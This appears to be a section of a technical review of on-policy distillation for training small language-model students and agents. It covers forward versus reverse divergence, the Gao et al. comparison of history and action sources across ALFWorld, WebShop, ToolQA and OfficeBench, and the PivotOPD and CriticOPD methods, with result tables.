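Cloning minimises the forward divergence, estimated from text the teacher wrote. This divergence weights each option by how often the teacher chooses it, so the student is penalised most for neglecting something the teacher does and tends to spread its probability over all the teacher's options. The reverse divergence uses the student's own choices as the weights. The largest penalty is then for doing something the teacher avoids, and the student tends to concentrate its probability on a few options to which the teacher gives high probability.

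A student that can match its teacher exactly brings both the forward and the reverse divergence to zero, so the choice between them matters mainly for a student that can't. Suppose the teacher either rewords a question or splits it. It rewords one kind of question half the time and another kind 99.9 percent of the time, and the student can't tell the two kinds apart. If both kinds are equally common, the forward divergence is lowest when the student rewords 75 percent of the time, and the reverse divergence is lowest when it rewords 97 percent of the time. A student that minimizes the reverse divergence therefore splits only 3 percent of questions, even among the kind the teacher splits half the time.

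Agarwal and colleagues say that forward divergence can lead a small student to give probability to tokens the teacher would hardly ever write, while reverse divergence makes the student's output less varied. They found that which divergence worked best depended on the task.

### Actions the student almost never tries

Grading the student's own text does little for an action it almost never tries, which is why PivotOPD trains recovery on other text. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, worked out how large the problem is for the cheaper version of the loss. When the student writes a token to which it gave probability $p$, a small update changes that probability by between one and two times

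$$\eta\,|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the token's score. Take a token to which the teacher gives 90 percent. If the student gives it 30 percent, the expression comes to $0.16\eta$. If the student gives it 0.1 percent, the score is six times as large, but the expression falls to $0.007\eta$. The student also writes the token 300 times less often, so it gets far fewer of these already tiny updates.

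He and colleagues showed this effect in agents by training Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld with a standard form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher was a copy of the model given extra information. The share of tasks the student failed fell from 79 to 56 percent, but the share it failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 percent. At those mistakes, training cut the median probability of the original wrong action from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the probability of the right action stayed below 1 percent at every one of them, because most of the probability had moved to other actions. In their restart test, this student recovered more often than the untrained model from 20 of the 72 mistakes, less often from 4, and equally often from 48.

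In text generation, the same weakness can produce loops. Zhang and colleagues studied a student and teacher that favored different tokens for ending an answer. The teacher's grades made the student less likely to produce its usual ending token but didn't train it to use the teacher's instead. With continued training, the student's answers became long and repetitive. In one batch, a single ending token accounted for 32 percent of the influence that 200 sampled positions had on one another's updates, so a strong mismatch at one token can disturb what the student learns elsewhere.

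In these loops, the student still matched the teacher closely, token by token. Thinking Machines claims that the reverse divergence is "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. The loops are a problem for this claim. Once a text has repeated itself several times, the teacher would probably predict another repetition, so a low divergence is weak evidence that the text is good.

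To fix this, Zhang and colleagues switch to the forward divergence wherever the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher prefers. This raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points in maths and 2.9 to 3.4 points in coding, compared with the less compute-intensive version of on-policy distillation. The tests used single answers rather than agent tasks.

### Separating the history from the current action

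For an agent, "the student's own text" can mean either the history of all finished turns or the part of the current action that the agent has already written. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied the two independently in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*.

Suppose an agent has to heat an egg but has picked up a tomato, and the history shows this mistake. A teacher that writes the next action from the beginning can note that the tomato is the wrong object and have the agent put it down. But if the student has already begun with "I have the egg, so now I need the microwave", the teacher can only grade what comes next, and going to the microwave is a sensible continuation.

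This gives four kinds of training data:

| History from | Current action from | Closest familiar method |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | Imitating the teacher's trajectories |
| Student | Teacher | DAgger |
| Teacher | Student | Replaying teacher histories for the student to continue |
| Student | Student | Ordinary on-policy distillation |

The loss was the same for all four:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{h,u}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid h,u,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h,u)\big)\right]$$

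Here $h$ is the history and $u$ is the part of the current action written so far. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before this training that also receives $g$, a page of guidance covering general strategies, tool use and common mistakes. The student learns to act as if it had received the guidance too.

Gao and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3, in four environments. ToolQA consists of questions that require looking things up in databases and documents, and OfficeBench consists of tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets. The other two were ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. They trained for eight rounds and collected new text from the latest student after each one. Within each setting, every version got the same number of examples.

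The table gives success rates in percent. In the last four column headings, the first word is the source of the history and the second is the source of the current action.

| Model | Environment | Untrained | Teacher, teacher | Student, teacher | Teacher, student | Student, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ToolQA | 17.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | OfficeBench | 7.0 | 70.9 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 65.9 |
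| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 37.2 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 6.6 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | ToolQA | 19.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | OfficeBench | 7.8 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | ALFWorld | 42.3 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | WebShop | 9.1 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| Ministral-3 | ToolQA | 15.4 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 78.2 |
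| Ministral-3 | OfficeBench | 8.5 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| Ministral-3 | ALFWorld | 38.4 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3 | WebShop | 9.7 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 64.4 |

Training on student histories with teacher actions did best in 10 of the 12 settings and fell 0.6 points short of the best in the other two. Ordinary on-policy distillation came last in all 12, behind even training on text that came entirely from the teacher. This counts against taking the theory of compounding errors to mean that more on-policy data is always better.

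The best version beat all-teacher text by a small margin, about two points on average for each model. The consistency of this gain is more persuasive than any single comparison, because the reported standard errors reflect repeated tests of the trained students, not repeated training. Ordinary on-policy distillation trailed the best version by much more, an average of 10.2 points for the 8B model, 7.7 for Qwen3-14B and 6.8 for Ministral-3. The gap was largest for the 8B model, but one model of that size is weak evidence for a trend with size.

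In Gao and colleagues' experiments, switching from forward to reverse divergence changed no success rate by more than 0.8 points. In PivotOPD, by contrast, a reverse version of recovery training did much worse than the forward one. This is probably because the teacher in PivotOPD's reverse version graded text the student had written, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the teacher's text when they changed the direction.

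### How often the teacher gets to correct something

Gao and colleagues also report numbers relevant to premise 3. They had a large model check a sample of the training histories for errors that the agent had not yet corrected. The model also judged whether the teacher's next action recognised such an error, and whether that action dealt with it or took a suitable step towards doing so.

| Model | History from | Histories with an uncorrected error | Errors recognised | Recognised errors addressed |
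|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Student | 85.0% | 77.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Teacher | 19.1% | 90.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Student | 82.7% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Teacher | 14.0% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Ministral-3 | Student | 83.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Ministral-3 | Teacher | 15.7% | 88.1% | 82.9% |

Multiplying across each row gives the share of examples in which the teacher demonstrates a correction, which is 54 to 56 percent with student histories and 11 to 14 percent with teacher histories. The teacher's own trajectories therefore contain at most about a quarter as many corrections. These teachers are small models given a page of advice. A frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes, so its trajectories might contain even fewer corrections.

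Ordinary on-policy distillation also uses student histories, which supply the same opportunities for correction, so its poor results must come from the other level, the student's unfinished action. To check this, Gao and colleagues took 100 student histories with uncorrected errors from each environment. The teacher either wrote the next action from scratch or continued one that the student had begun. The table shows the share of actions that the judging model rated appropriate.

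| What the teacher had to continue | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, a fresh action | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| The student's reasoning | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| The student's reasoning and half its command | 56.2% | 60.2% |

The history is identical in every row, so the drop comes from what the student has generated in the current turn. Once the student has generated half of a bad command, even a well-informed teacher often has no good way to finish it.

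### Restarting the students from the same mistakes

Gao and colleagues tested recovery directly with Qwen3-14B. They collected 100 faulty histories from the untrained model's failures in each of ToolQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, and had all four trained students continue from them. The student trained on student histories with teacher actions ranked first both at correcting the existing error and at eventually finishing the task.

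When starting fresh, the two students trained on teacher histories beat the one trained with ordinary on-policy distillation by four to eight points in these environments. When starting from the faulty histories, they finished about as many tasks as that student. Their advantage must therefore come mostly from making fewer or less serious mistakes. The argument against imitation predicts this pattern of good scores on ordinary tests without matching skill at recovery.

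The test has two weaknesses. All the errors came from the untrained model, and the students trained on student histories had already seen errors of that kind in their first round of training. The test also doesn't compare the students' recovery rates with the untrained model's on the same histories, so the result is consistent with imitation failing to teach recovery, but it can't show whether imitation damages the ability to recover.

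Repetition followed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues examined 80 test tasks per environment and counted the attempts in which a student repeated a failed action. Students trained on all-teacher text did this in 14 to 20 percent of attempts, depending on the model, while those trained on student histories and teacher actions did it in 7 to 9 percent. Ordinary on-policy distillation had the highest rates, at 20 to 22 percent. One sentence in the paper says this method led to fewer repeated failures, but the published counts show the opposite. However, two of the three students trained on all-teacher text followed explicit rules more reliably than any other version of the same model.

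### Why the weakest data still helps in a mixture

Ordinary on-policy data did worst alone but helped in combination with the other kinds. When Gao and colleagues compared mixtures with the same total number of examples, an equal mixture of all four kinds beat one with more all-teacher text in place of the fully student-written quarter. For Qwen3-14B, the equal mixture also beat the best single kind by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

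The overall amount of student text didn't explain this. A mixture of half all-teacher and half all-student data and a mixture of the two crossed kinds both contain exactly as many student histories and student-begun actions as the equal mixture, but both did worse. Raising the crossed kinds to three quarters of the data, with an eighth each for the all-teacher and all-student kinds, improved results in every setting by a further 0.1 to 1.9 points.

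Timing also mattered. In the equal mixture, using most of the all-teacher data in the first four rounds put the student 8.7 to 13.2 points ahead by round four, but only 0.7 to 2.0 points ahead at the end. Saving most of the all-student data for the last four rounds gave a final gain of 2.0 to 2.9 points, and doing both gave the best final scores.

A likely explanation is that a deployed agent always continues sentences it began itself, and only training on actions the student began teaches it to do this. Early in training, these beginnings are often too poor for the teacher to do much with, but its grades become more useful as they improve. This would also explain why developers so often clone first and then distil on-policy.

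### What changes with a different teacher

Gao and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, which made the comparison clean but removed two of the problems raised in the argument against imitation. The teacher writes in the student's style, and its only extra ability comes from a page of guidance. The study therefore tests premise 3, about missing situations, well but hardly tests premise 2, about unsuitable reasoning. Training on all-teacher text might have done much worse if the text had come from a large model with different habits.

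The students are also at the upper end of what people call small. The tasks were short, with at most 15 actions (32 in ALFWorld), and the Qwen3 models ran without their long reasoning mode.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage of teacher-written actions would hold with a different teacher. Li and colleagues trained coding agents with a separate, larger teacher, and those agents also did better with actions the teacher wrote than with on-policy distillation. They suggest that weak students fail early in a long repair, so the teacher ends up grading attempts that are already bound to fail. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer can't use it with a closed model that returns only text.

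Other evidence suggests that the results depend heavily on how the teacher and student are related. Zhang and colleagues paired one 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with two students of similar size. One was the model from which the teacher had been made, and it learned well almost everywhere. The other came from a different family and gave much less probability to the tokens the teacher preferred. Training moved it further from the teacher in some of the places where the two had disagreed most. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion, that the method needs a teacher whose way of thinking is compatible with the student's and who can also do something the student hasn't already learned. So on-policy distillation doesn't escape the problem of style, because an incompatible teacher still grades the student's output against its own style.

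### When the teacher continues a mistake it can see

An example from Thinking Machines shows how grading can go wrong within a single answer. The student has to say how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, but it treats the question as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher penalises the phrases that led the student to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the arithmetic before it.

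*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the extent to which a teacher follows such errors. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, partway through on-policy distillation, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect student solutions to maths problems, cut each one at several points, and had the teacher finish it 16 times from each cut.

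When the teacher took over a correct student solution, it reached the right answer at least 93 percent of the time, no matter where it started. The researchers separately examined 85 incorrect solutions to problems the teacher could usually solve alone. The teacher solved these problems 82 percent of the time from scratch, but only 29 percent of the time when it started seven eighths of the way through the student's solution. Half of its failures from that point ended in the same wrong answer as the student's, compared with 8 percent of its failures from scratch.

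The teacher could still identify mistakes. When the researchers asked it to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions, 73 to 81 percent of those it listed were real. The share was about as high for solutions the teacher nearly always failed to finish correctly as for those it nearly always finished correctly. This figure doesn't account for errors the teacher missed. Still, a model evidently behaves quite differently when asked to criticise a text than when asked to continue it. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher would rarely have reached the right answer, so much of its grading gave the student no useful guidance.

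In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, by contrast, a teacher that took over from a struggling agent could still finish the task. The results probably differ because of where the teacher steps in. An agent's teacher starts a new turn, often with a new observation, while the maths teacher had to continue from the middle of the student's argument. Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their teachers did well at the start of a turn and worse the further into it they had to begin.

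### Grading with a critique

If a teacher can recognise errors that it fails to correct, a developer can make it write the criticism down before it grades. The method in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, called CriticOPD, works like this:

1. The student solves a problem. If the answer is right, training proceeds as in ordinary on-policy distillation.
2. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the solution alongside the correct answer and lists the errors, with a short fix for each.
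3. The student keeps its solution up to the last listed error, reads the critique, and writes the rest again.
4. The teacher grades the new part with the critique in view. The student learns from the grades without seeing the critique.

With $c$ for the critique and $\tau$ for the point where the rewriting starts, the loss for one rewritten solution is

$$\sum_{t\ge\tau} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid s_t,c)\big)$$

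The mistakes stay in $s_t$, as in PivotOPD's recovery training, and every word the student trains on is its own.

The critique makes the teacher much better at distinguishing whether the student is correcting an error or carrying on with it. The researchers compared short continuations of both kinds. Without the critique, the corrections scored only 0.24 higher per token. With it, they scored 1.47 higher.

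The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 34.1 |
| Imitating the teacher's solutions | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 50.1 |
| CriticOPD | 38.9 | 54.7 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation beat imitation here, by 11 points for the smaller student, whereas Gao and colleagues found the reverse with agents. One difference is that these students had a separate, larger teacher, so imitation required them to reproduce another model's solutions. In Gao and colleagues' study, the teacher's text was already close to what the student would write. We would expect this contrast if unfamiliar style is a large part of why imitation harms small students, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

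CriticOPD's gains depended on the critique. When the student saw only the right answer, its average fell by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary on-policy distillation, probably because it learned to state answers without deriving them. When the teacher rather than the student wrote the new ending, the average fell by only 0.7 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

CriticOPD also improved recovery, but only slightly. The researchers compared a student trained with CriticOPD to one trained by ordinary on-policy distillation. Both students continued partial solutions that the untrained student had written for problems from a benchmark outside the training data. The CriticOPD student did no better when the partial solution was correct, but when it was incorrect, it succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, and about 4 points more often when it took over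 near the end of the solution. Part of this gain came from writing longer answers.

The method needs a reference to guide the critic and a way to tell whether an attempt failed. Unit tests could detect failed attempts in software repair, but the experiments covered only maths. Critiquing an agent would also be harder than critiquing a maths solution, because the student can rewrite a paragraph freely but may have to restore the environment before it can take a different action.
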